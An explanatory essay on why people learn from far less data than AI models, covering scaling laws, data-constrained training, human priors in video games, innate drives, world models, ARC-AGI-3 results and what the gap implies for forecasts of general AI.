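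Self-driving cars may be a better case for the size explanation. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. A driver's brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. If driving follows a law like Chinchilla's, a size term six times the data term would be enough to explain a thousandfold difference in data, the low end of Patel's estimate for driving. But the real difference in size is probably smaller, because only part of the brain is involved in driving and image networks can reuse the same parameters across the whole picture.

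### Does the formula apply to brains?

Patel used the Chinchilla constants to argue that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. That is far too little to close the gap, so Patel concluded that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on whether the Chinchilla formula holds for something like a brain.

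There are good reasons to doubt that the law applies to the brain. It describes models that see each piece of text once, usually with many tokens per parameter, whereas a person with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens has 500,000 synapses per token. Even in the original study, the law fitted badly for the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter (less than 0.4), and Besiroglu and colleagues left those runs out of their main fit.

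But those five runs had unusually high losses, so the formula overestimated how well large networks perform with little data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found something similar when they trained networks of five sizes on the same 100 million tokens. The largest network did worst after a single pass through the text, but best when they used many passes and strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero and so makes the network less likely to memorise the text.

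| Parameters | Loss after one pass | Loss after many passes with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 4.87 | 3.62 |
| 140 million | 4.96 | 3.47 |
| 257 million | 5.03 | 3.42 |
| 664 million | 5.02 | 3.37 |
| 1.4 billion | 5.30 | 3.34 |

A large network can therefore make good use of a small amount of text, but only with a suitable training method. Adding parameters also helps less as the network grows. Going from 72 to 140 million parameters lowered the loss by 0.14, while going from 664 million to 1.4 billion lowered it by only 0.03.

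Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in the form of the Chinchilla law. Because it simply adds the size and data terms, it predicts that a given cut in data raises the loss by the same amount in every model. In their experiments, the cut hurt larger models more. They proposed a formula that combines the two shortages before converting them into a loss:

loss = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Here U is the number of unique tokens, and ρ sets how sharply the network shifts from being limited by size to being limited by data. This formula predicted the results for 400 million tokens with about a fifth of the Chinchilla law's error. *Skaling* (2026) likewise reports that a law linking size and data usually predicts better than one that adds a separate term for each.

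Under the new formula, there is still a limit to how much size can help. For an infinitely large network, the fitted loss is 0.306 + 2.249 × U^(−0.125), where U is the number of training tokens in billions. Such a network would need 4.4 times less data to match a 72-million-parameter network trained on 400 million tokens, but only 1.25 times less to match a 1.4-billion-parameter one. So Patel's main point, that the benefit of size alone runs out, doesn't depend on the Chinchilla formula.

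A more serious problem is that all these formulas predict loss. Language models have been better than people at guessing the next token since at least 2022, so people don't reach a frontier model's loss with 200 million tokens or any other amount. With that little language, people can still hold conversations, solve new problems and learn jobs. A formula for loss can't predict how much data a brain-sized network would need to do those things. This makes Patel's conclusion less certain, but it isn't evidence that size explains the gap.

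### Training with little text and ample computing power

Researchers have recently begun to study how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text when computing power is unlimited. This matters to companies because their computing power is growing much faster than the supply of good text.

Kim and colleagues trained networks on 200 million tokens, about as much language as a person takes in by 18. They began with the usual approach of repeating the text and adding parameters. It stopped working once the networks began to overfit, and the best loss was 3.75. With weight decay up to 30 times the usual strength, the loss kept falling as the networks grew to 1.4 billion parameters:

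loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

N is in billions here, so a network with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the predicted limit for an infinitely large one. If the fit holds, making the network as large as the brain would hardly help.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better than building one bigger network. Three networks of 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than a single network of any size was predicted to reach. One explanation is that each network learns different patterns from the same text. The estimated loss was 3.17 in the limit where both the size and the number of networks go to infinity.

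The final network didn't need to be large. Kim and colleagues had eight networks generate new text, then trained one 300-million-parameter network on a mixture of this and the original text. It kept 83% of the benefit of averaging and again beat the predicted limit for a single network of any size. A network trained partly on text from another network of its own size roughly matched that limit. These results count against size as the main explanation, because using the same text better achieved as much as unlimited parameters were predicted to.

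Repeating the text more often doesn't get around the limit. Qin and colleagues measured how much fresh text would help as much as the repeats. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fit implies that endless repetition helps a network with 14 million parameters no more than adding fresh text about 19 times as long as the original. For a network with 600 million parameters, the figure is only about four times. The benefit of paraphrasing the text with another model also had a ceiling, which fell even faster as network size increased.

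*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains why large networks benefit less from repeated data. In the simplest version of the paper's law, each repeat adds a penalty proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of different tokens. A network ten times as large therefore has ten times the penalty on the same data. Strong weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70%. A larger network could still do better with fewer repeats. With 500 million tokens and the same amount of computation, a network with 2.2 billion parameters did better after three passes than one with 700 million did after ten.

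The largest reduction in data on general text comes from the company Q Labs. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and saved a copy after every two passes through the text. After a warm-up, each new copy learned from the previous copy's predictions as well as from the text. They then averaged the predictions of many copies, giving more weight to those that worked well together. Their longest experiment, which used 960 passes in total, matched the loss of ordinary models trained on 1.29 billion tokens.

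The savings in the table are relative to different baselines, so they can't simply be multiplied or ranked.

| Method | Text | Saving in data | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One larger network with strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 2.1 times measured, 2.3 at the estimated limit | Ordinary training with repeats |
| Several large networks averaged (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times measured, 5.2 at the estimated limit | Ordinary training with repeats |
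| Hiding random words during training (Xu and colleagues) | 200 to 400 million tokens | About 1.3 times at the estimated limit | Strong weight decay alone |
| Many saved copies averaged (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | 12.9 times on loss, 16 on three question-answering tests | Ordinary models of three sizes |
| Eight networks averaged, in further training on mathematics (Kim and colleagues) | 4 billion tokens | 17.5 times | Ordinary further training on 73 billion tokens |

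The figure of 12.9 looks much larger than Kim and colleagues' 5.2 partly because it was measured against a weaker baseline. Averaging eight separately trained networks had already given a tenfold saving in data over that baseline. The mathematics result is impressive, but the model had already learned from a huge amount of text before the experiment began. A good deal of the improvement also came from smaller training batches, which the comparison model didn't use.

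Extra computation can help without extra parameters. In the BabyLM setting, Gülbahar and colleagues passed each word through the same layers several times. With 100 million words, their model scored higher on every test than a version of GPT-BERT that only predicts the next word. Mandal and colleagues' networks also ran ten of their 30 layers five times. A network may therefore need more processing per word rather than more parameters to store what it learns.

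Even if the 12.9-fold saving carried over to frontier models, they would still use nearly 4,000 times as much data as a person. Some of that gap exists because a frontier model knows much more, and training methods for scarce data are improving quickly. The largest networks in the experiments also had only 18 parameters per token of text, compared with the brain's 500,000 synapses per token. A brain-sized network might do far better with a learning method suited to so many connections and so little data. But the learning method would then explain much of the gap, and size would help only because the method could use it.

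## Could inherited knowledge, innate drives or a better algorithm account for the gap?

Inherited knowledge, innate drives and a better algorithm could together account for much of the gap, though nobody has measured how much each contributes. The evidence is strongest for prior knowledge. People who can't use what they already know take about ten times as long to finish a new video game, and a program that starts with concepts of objects and goals learns such games about as fast as people do. Artificial networks that learn a model of a game and practise in that model have also beaten human scores after two hours of play. The case for innate drives is plausible but mostly untested. In September 2026 a language model learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed, but trained models still seem to need a lot of data to learn each new trade.

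### What players already know

A prior is what a learner already knows or assumes about a task before seeing any of the task's data, whether inherited or learned earlier. It reduces the data needed by ruling out possibilities in advance. Suppose a learner has to find the right rule among about a million, and each observation eliminates half of those left. The learner needs 20 observations, or only four if its prior has already ruled out all but 16 rules.

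*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on such knowledge. The first game had a robot, a princess, ladders and hazards, but no instructions. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 inputs. When the researchers redrew the same game with meaningless textures, another forty people took two minutes and about 6,500 inputs. A learning program with built-in curiosity needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

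In a larger game, players had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a hostile creature. Each version had 120 new players.

| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
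| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Confusing background, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

The most general knowledge helped most. Knowing what a key is for mattered less than expecting things that stand out to be worth investigating, or things that look alike to behave alike. With all the cues hidden, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average of 20 minutes may understate the difficulty, because so many people gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

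To check whether the altered pictures were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues tested the learning program on similar changes to the smaller game. Hiding the objects, their meanings or the usable surfaces made no significant difference. But the program needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole picture and so has that prior built in.

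These results give a rough estimate of how much the visual cues explain. On the first game, the program needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people did. Hiding the cues in the larger game made people about 11 times slower. If the two games were comparable, that would leave a factor of about 120 for other causes. This remainder doesn't measure how much better people's learning method is, because the players still knew that things fall and that the left key moves a character left, and the program was an early design.

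### A program that starts with objects and goals

A more direct test is to give a machine some of this knowledge. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues built a program called EMPA and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games (*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, 2021). EMPA starts by assuming that a game contains several kinds of object, that each kind moves in its own way, that something may happen when two kinds touch, and that certain conditions win or lose the game. It learns the details by playing.

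EMPA weighs possible sets of rules with Bayes' theorem:

p(rules | observations) ∝ p(observations | rules) × p(rules)

The last term is the prior. If two sets of rules start out equally likely, and one gave what just happened a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.1, the first is now nine times as likely as the second. EMPA then uses the most likely rules to simulate possible moves. It also tries to make objects touch if it hasn't yet observed the result.

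Even with ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games. About 125 yes-or-no answers would identify one of them if each answer ruled out half the remaining possibilities. People and EMPA usually finished within about a thousand actions, which could easily provide that much information to a learner that chose informative actions.

Tsividis and colleagues scored learning as follows:

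efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels in 500 steps scores 1 × 5/500 = 0.01. One who wins two of the five in 50,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/50,000 = 0.000016. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. A standard deep-learning program, DDQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22 of those. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to win two and hadn't won the others after a million.

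EMPA had a lot of help. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to find them in an image. Its possible rules were written in a language used to program games of this kind, so the correct rules were bound to be among them, a guarantee that a child doesn't have. This prior knowledge wasn't enough on its own. When the researchers replaced EMPA's purposeful exploration with mostly random moves, it failed badly on many games. The study shows that suitable knowledge combined with planning can produce human learning speed in simple games, without neurons of any kind.

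### How much could people inherit?

Neither study separates inherited knowledge from knowledge learned in childhood, and some of it, such as knowledge of keys and ladders, must be learned. If most of the useful prior knowledge comes from childhood, it explains why adults learn games quickly but not how children acquired that knowledge from so little data. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and later learn about similarity, then about particular objects. This is roughly the order of importance of these kinds of knowledge in the games. The early start suggests that some of this knowledge is innate, though infants have already had two months of visual experience by then.

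People sometimes answer that evolution has done the brain's pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text). Patel objects that the genome is far too small to hold trained parameters. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes for the genome is too high, and correcting it strengthens the objection. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which takes two bits to record because there are four possible kinds, so the total is about 0.75 gigabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, over 6,000 times as much. If the whole genome were used only to describe the brain's 100 trillion synapses, it would have 0.00006 bits for each.

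This rules out inheriting anything like a trained network, but a useful prior can be short. The expectation that distinct objects are worth exploring would take up almost no space. In 2026 Lee and colleagues trained a language model on wordless, moving grid patterns generated by simple random rules before training it on ordinary text. After 160 million tokens of these patterns, it learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network without them. Starting with ten times as many tokens of web text helped less. A few lines of code can therefore generate a prior that helps with language, although this gain is tiny compared with a 50,000-fold gap.

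Sutskever raised a different objection in the interview with Patel. He accepted that evolution has probably helped people a great deal with vision, hearing and movement. At five, he recalled, he could recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having spent most of his time at home. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He argued that if people also learn these subjects quickly and reliably, they may "have just better machine learning, period".

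That argument is strong against a separate inherited prior for each skill but weaker against general priors, because notions of object, cause and goal could help someone follow a program as well as a game. People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to learn, so these subjects may suit whatever priors the brain already has. Even if Sutskever is right, better machine learning could mean a better algorithm running on ordinary neurons.

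### Innate drives

A genome too small to store the brain's parameters could still specify the goals that guide its learning. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, argued this to Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Training needs a loss or reward function, which measures how badly or how well the network is doing. Language models mostly have simple ones, such as the error in predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many such functions, which vary by region and age and together work as a built-in curriculum.

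It is hard to see how genes could do this, since they can't refer to anything a person has yet to learn about. Marblestone borrows an answer from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers it with innate responses. With spiders, it would work like this:

1. Innate circuits deep in the brain detect something small and dark scuttling towards the body and trigger a flinch.
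2. A region that learns, such as the amygdala, picks up whatever activity in the rest of the brain tends to come just before a flinch.
3. The cortex has meanwhile learned a general concept of spiders, which becomes active at the word as well as the sight.
4. The sentence "there's a spider on your back" now sets off the same alarm, and the alarm guides further learning.

Genes need to specify only the crude detector and the flinch. Patel said that a reward function can be a single line of code. A thousand lines of 100 characters each would be 100 kilobytes, or about 1/7,500 of the genome.

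Marblestone cites recent atlases of cell types in the mouse brain as evidence. The lower regions, which house the innate responses, have far more kinds of cell than the cortex. Evolution would need specialised cells to wire up specific reflexes, whereas a general learning system can repeat the same few types. The atlases are reasonable evidence about where the innate detail lies, but they don't show that it makes learning faster, because hunger, sleep and body temperature need special circuits too.

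Sutskever's version has a clearer link to data efficiency. He suggested that emotions act partly as a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result arrives. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game. A teenage driver likewise senses a bad turn without an instructor's score. Sutskever said that a value function makes learning faster, as an explanation of this gap requires, but doesn't make anything newly possible. His biological example is less convincing. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. This case is about making decisions, and is little evidence of how many examples the man needed to learn something.

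Curiosity is the innate drive with the best evidence from AI. DeepMind's Agent57, which is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, was the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a set of Atari games, including some where points are very rare. Curiosity made the hard games learnable, but the program still played far more than any person does to learn them.

Marblestone concedes that language models have learned language without eye contact or an interest in other people, both of which he thinks children need. He adds that a learner's starting point may determine which drives it needs. Byrnes supplied much of the theory, but he appears to attribute most of the gap to the brain's learning algorithm. Drives may affect which experiences a child seeks out more than how much the child learns from each one.

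### Learning a model and practising inside it

Developers train many language models by trial and error after pretraining. As Sutskever described the basic method, the model works through a whole problem, a grader scores the answer, and training applies that score to every step. Researchers call this model-free learning, because the learner never has to predict what its actions will do. Model-based reinforcement learning adds such predictions:

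1. The learner acts for a while and records what happened.
2. It trains a world model, a network that predicts the next situation and reward from the present situation and a chosen action.
3. It starts from recorded situations and imagines what would follow from various actions.
4. It practises on these imagined futures, learning to prefer the actions that turn out well.
5. It acts again, and the new records correct the world model where its predictions were wrong.

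A learner that takes 1,000 real steps and imagines ten 15-step futures from each gets 150,000 imagined steps of practice. A world model can also serve more than one goal. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectured that a good player of the Atari game Frostbite could switch to a new goal with little or no further practice, by using what they already know about how the game works to make a new plan.

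EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, shows how much this can save. It simulates the results of a small sample of possible moves and concentrates on the most promising. It also goes back over old experience as its model improves, and draws new lessons from it. The researchers allowed it about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. They scored it with a common formula:

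normalised score = (program − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

A score of 1 matches the human reference. EfficientZero V2's median was 1.29 and its mean 2.43, and it beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. A few very high scores raised the mean, such as 62,000 points on Asterix against the human score of 8,500. On Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 against the human score of about 70,000. The program did well where it could learn from frequent rewards but badly where a person would have guessed what to look for, which again suggests that people's prior knowledge matters.

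Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), used the same idea in a richer world. It learned a model of the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised entirely inside that model. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of actions in the right order, and Dreamer 4 was the first program to do it without playing the real game during training. It did much better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data. To learn most of what actions do, the world model needed a record of the player's key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours. Still, 2,500 hours is more than five months of a person's waking life, and more Minecraft than a beginner needs to watch.

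#### Should imagined practice count?

Byrnes argues that the comparison should include imagined practice. The chess program AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the rest internally, he would find that interesting but would still consider the 40 million important. He adds that people pay little attention to their surroundings while replaying a memory or imagining a chess game, so this practice takes the place of other experience.

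Counting only real experience makes sense for an engineer with little data and plenty of computing power. But Byrnes's objection has force when the aim is to explain human learning. A person who spent every waking hour until 18 imagining chess games, at ten minutes each, would get through about 590,000, or 1.5% of AlphaZero's total. The brain would have to learn much more from each imagined game, or do most of its imagining unconsciously and much faster. Replay during sleep may provide some extra practice, but Byrnes doubts that fast unconscious simulation plays a large role.

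Self-driving cars are also a problem for this explanation. Waymo and Tesla already train their systems inside learned simulations of traffic, yet those systems still use far more driving data than a teenager does. A world model therefore isn't enough to learn from as little data as a person, though the small computers in the cars may be part of the reason for the difference.

Marblestone suggests that another algorithmic difference may be that each part of the cortex learns to predict any of its inputs from any of the others, whereas a language model directly predicts only what comes next. GPT-BERT, which learns to fill in blanks as well as predict the next word, scored higher than GPT-2 on the BabyLM grammar test. This result is consistent with Marblestone's idea, but the two models also differed in other ways.

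### Learning after training

Most comparisons in this debate are between an educated person and a network that starts with random parameters. A trained language model is a better match for the person. It will often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example. This ability, called in-context learning, resembles the way a child who already knows about horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from one picture.

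ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, tests this ability with unfamiliar games that require no language or outside knowledge beyond basic notions that people share. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% at launch. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people playing for the first time, so it measures data efficiency as well as success. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

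Scores also depend heavily on the test setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, the developer's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6's score. With them, GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup.

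| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The figures up to July come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and those for September come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score, and Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it came from the adapted setup. The two standard scores for November come from Zvi Mowshowitz's posts that month.

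Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% come from different setups, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, though many people compared them. In the same setup, the score still rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. ARC Prize, which runs the test, prefers the standard setup for comparing developers on equal terms and thinks a future general AI should succeed in it. The adapted setup seems fairer for a comparison with people, who can also remember what they were thinking a move ago.

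In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. The baseline for each level was the median among players who completed it. The players came from a pool of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize hadn't selected for puzzle skill. Once a model had worked out how a game operated, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

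Astra's notes look a lot like EMPA's internal workings. Astra tracked objects and their positions in its own compact notation, wrote down rules for how they interacted, and planned sequences of moves. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it built simulators and planners for individual games. Zeng and colleagues had deliberately made other models work this way by having them write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions, and use it to plan. They reported a score of 99% on the public games with two Claude models, though ARC Prize hadn't verified it.

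So a network of point neurons with a rich enough prior can learn some unfamiliar tasks from less new experience than people need. But it acquired that prior from far more data than a person sees, and we can't tell from the results how much practice on similar puzzles its training included. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs.

### New trades still take a lot of data

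Patel thinks the gap persists after pretraining. Developers pay lawyers to write realistic company filings, consultants to write market research, and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. By Patel's account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce examples and marking schemes. Someone who already knows how to program doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language. A student may also try a textbook problem only once or twice, while a model in training may attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times.

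This is the best objection to explaining everything by priors, because the model has already had general training. But the number of experts a company hires doesn't measure the minimum a model needs. Companies want a product that handles thousands of variations correctly from the first day, and the experts' fees are small compared with the revenue. A fairer test would give a trained model and a new employee the same few weeks of instruction and compare their work.

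Success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't seem to carry over completely to real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. The models might have failed because they couldn't learn what the job required, or for another reason, such as judging their own work poorly. The short games in ARC-AGI-3 also hardly test whether a model can keep what it has learned in context.

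### What is left for neurons to explain?

The rival explanations overlap. EMPA combines a prior, a form of curiosity and a world model, and it learned less well without the curiosity. Programmers have built all three into machines without dendrites. The complexity of neurons would therefore have to explain whatever gap remained between a person and a machine that had all three features and as much experience as a child. Nobody has built such a machine outside small worlds like video games, so that gap could be large or zero.

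One of the rival explanations, that the brain learns a world model, might itself depend on dendrites. A pyramidal neuron receives sensory input and feedback on different dendrites, so it would be well placed to compare a prediction with what actually happened, which is how a world model learns. The upper dendrites that carried a hidden rule in mice, and those that carried signals about reward and error, would also fit such a system. These experiments show what information reaches the dendrites, but they don't establish that the brain uses it to train a world model.

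Patel asked Marblestone whether the machinery inside cells adds to what the synapses do or only keeps them working. Marblestone leaned towards the second view. To rescale all of a neuron's connections, for instance, the cell may have to send signals to its nucleus and back, while a computer just changes the numbers. He allowed some exceptions. Certain cells in the cerebellum, a region that helps time movements, seem to store the delay between a flash of light and a puff of air to the eye inside the cell, rather than in a chain of connections. But this delay is a single number, which an artificial network could store as one extra parameter.

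## Does the learning gap justify later forecasts of general AI?

The learning gap gives some reason to expect general AI later, but the complexity of neurons adds little to that reason. By late 2026, AI had solved a famous problem in mathematics and was doing a growing share of AI research, even though models still needed far more data than people do. AI remains weak at jobs that people learn mostly by doing them. Imitating a brain for a human lifetime would probably take no more arithmetic than the largest training runs, even if neurons are much more complex than the usual estimates assume. But nobody knows how long it will take to find the right learning method, and people who agree about the gap disagree widely about how it should affect forecasts.

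### When inefficient training pays

Patel wrote in June 2026 that AI companies mainly aim to automate office work and AI research. Neither aim necessarily requires a model that learns as quickly as a person, because companies can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. Suppose it costs $50 million in experts' fees and computing power to teach a model to prepare a common kind of tax return. Over a billion sessions, that is five cents per session. If the skill were instead the filing system of one firm, where 20 clerks earn $60,000 a year each, their wages would total $1.2 million a year, so the same training would take more than 40 years to pay for itself.

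Inefficient learning therefore matters most for work that is rare or that changes faster than a company can retrain its model. Patel points out that finding out how much of this work exists requires studying jobs rather than AI research. Older software took over much of the work of bank tellers and travel agents because that work was predictable. Patel thinks software engineers face unfamiliar problems every day, and was willing to bet that demand for them would be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

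Robots also need more data than people do to learn physical tasks. A person can learn to steer a robot arm by remote control within hours, while robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't manage complex, open-ended tasks. But if general AI only has to do intellectual work, robots' limited physical skills won't delay it.

Patel (2026) repeated the point about jobs in November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not work as Patel's video editor, and that AI was still worse than people at almost everything. A video editor has to learn one employer's taste from a few months of corrections, and a company cannot hire hundreds of experts in that taste because they do not exist.

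On the other hand, a model may not have to learn a job the way a person does. It can read a firm's manuals and past correspondence in an afternoon and keep notes on what it is told. Once it has learned a job, each additional copy costs only the computing power to run it. So a model that needs 100 times as much data as a person could still cost less than human workers wherever many people do similar work. If general AI only has to do most existing office work, it is therefore doubtful that it needs human data efficiency, which is step 3 of the argument.

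### What AI has done without human data efficiency

AI can become very capable at mathematics without learning efficiently. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes how quickly models improved. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could solve almost no school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps ones that nobody had seriously tried. Around October, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven chosen in 2000 as among the hardest in mathematics. AI has also produced hundreds of other results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had sought for decades.

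Models have done research mathematics while still training on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. In June, Patel doubted that training had become much more data-efficient in recent years and credited most of the progress to more and better data. A 2023 argument that such inefficient learners could never do research mathematics would therefore have been wrong.

However, mathematics suits inefficient learners unusually well. A computer can check many of the answers, so a model can practise on as many problems as its developer can afford. A mathematical problem also usually includes everything needed to understand it, while a manager's request rarely does. Even within mathematics, progress has been uneven. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. The mathematical results are strong evidence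 that general AI could do well-defined intellectual work without human data efficiency, but weaker evidence that it could do the video editor's job.

### Could AI find the missing method?

A model that can't learn a job quickly might still help discover how to build one that can. In June, Patel described this as the companies' plan for the harder jobs. They would automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve the problem of data efficiency. Patel left open whether the plan would work, but by November thought it probably would.

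The main argument is that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians mostly want to understand something, so a machine that settles many conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI developers mostly want a training method that works, even if nobody can explain it. They also make a lot of progress by combining existing ideas. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers were already using attention, its central component, before the 2017 transformer paper, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

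Cindy Wu, commenting on Patel's essay, objected that much of the difficulty in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't score well on without meeting the goal. Patel replied that some good measures already exist, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. Another would be how fast a model trained only on texts up to 1700 works out general relativity. This reply is stronger for data efficiency than for most goals, because researchers can count how many examples a learner used.

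Some of the experiments are also cheap. Take a model with 100 million parameters that goes ten times through 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens. At six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, its training takes:

6 × 100 million × 1.3 billion ≈ 8 × 10¹⁷ operations

A high-end chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish a training run in about half an hour, so 10,000 chips could test more than 400,000 designs in a day. An automated researcher could therefore search very widely for a method that learns more from a little text. But methods that help small models sometimes stop helping larger ones. Models trained on so few words also show hardly any in-context learning, one of the abilities that matter most here.

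Automated researchers might also make models more capable without making them learn from less data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can work on both without being experts in anything else, so AI that is good at machine-learning research could too.

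#### How much AI is speeding up research

There is evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI. Patel also cites Anthropic's own figures, in which Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day in one summer.

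In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is more sceptical of METR's estimate, noting that Anthropic commissioned it, redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public. The redactions do make the estimate hard for outsiders to judge. METR was also fairly unsure of it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Faster progress on well-defined tasks also need not mean faster progress on learning from little data, which METR did not measure separately.

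### What would a lifetime of brain-like learning cost?

Even if researchers found the brain's learning method, it might need more computing power than anyone could afford. Step 4, that reproducing the cause is costly or far off, could therefore still be true. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) would be enough.

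Carlsmith begins with the signals that cross synapses. In the simplest model each signal costs one FLOP, because it only adds the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving cell:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Carlsmith's range for signalling and learning together is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The higher top end allows for more complicated synapses, for the process that determines whether a neuron fires, and for learning. That process includes what dendrites do, and he accepts that it may be a quite complex function of the cell's inputs. He argues, though, that a process inside a cell affects what the brain can do only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model can leave out or summarise everything else. He treats learning as the processes that change these functions over time, including the growth and death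 of synapses and cells.

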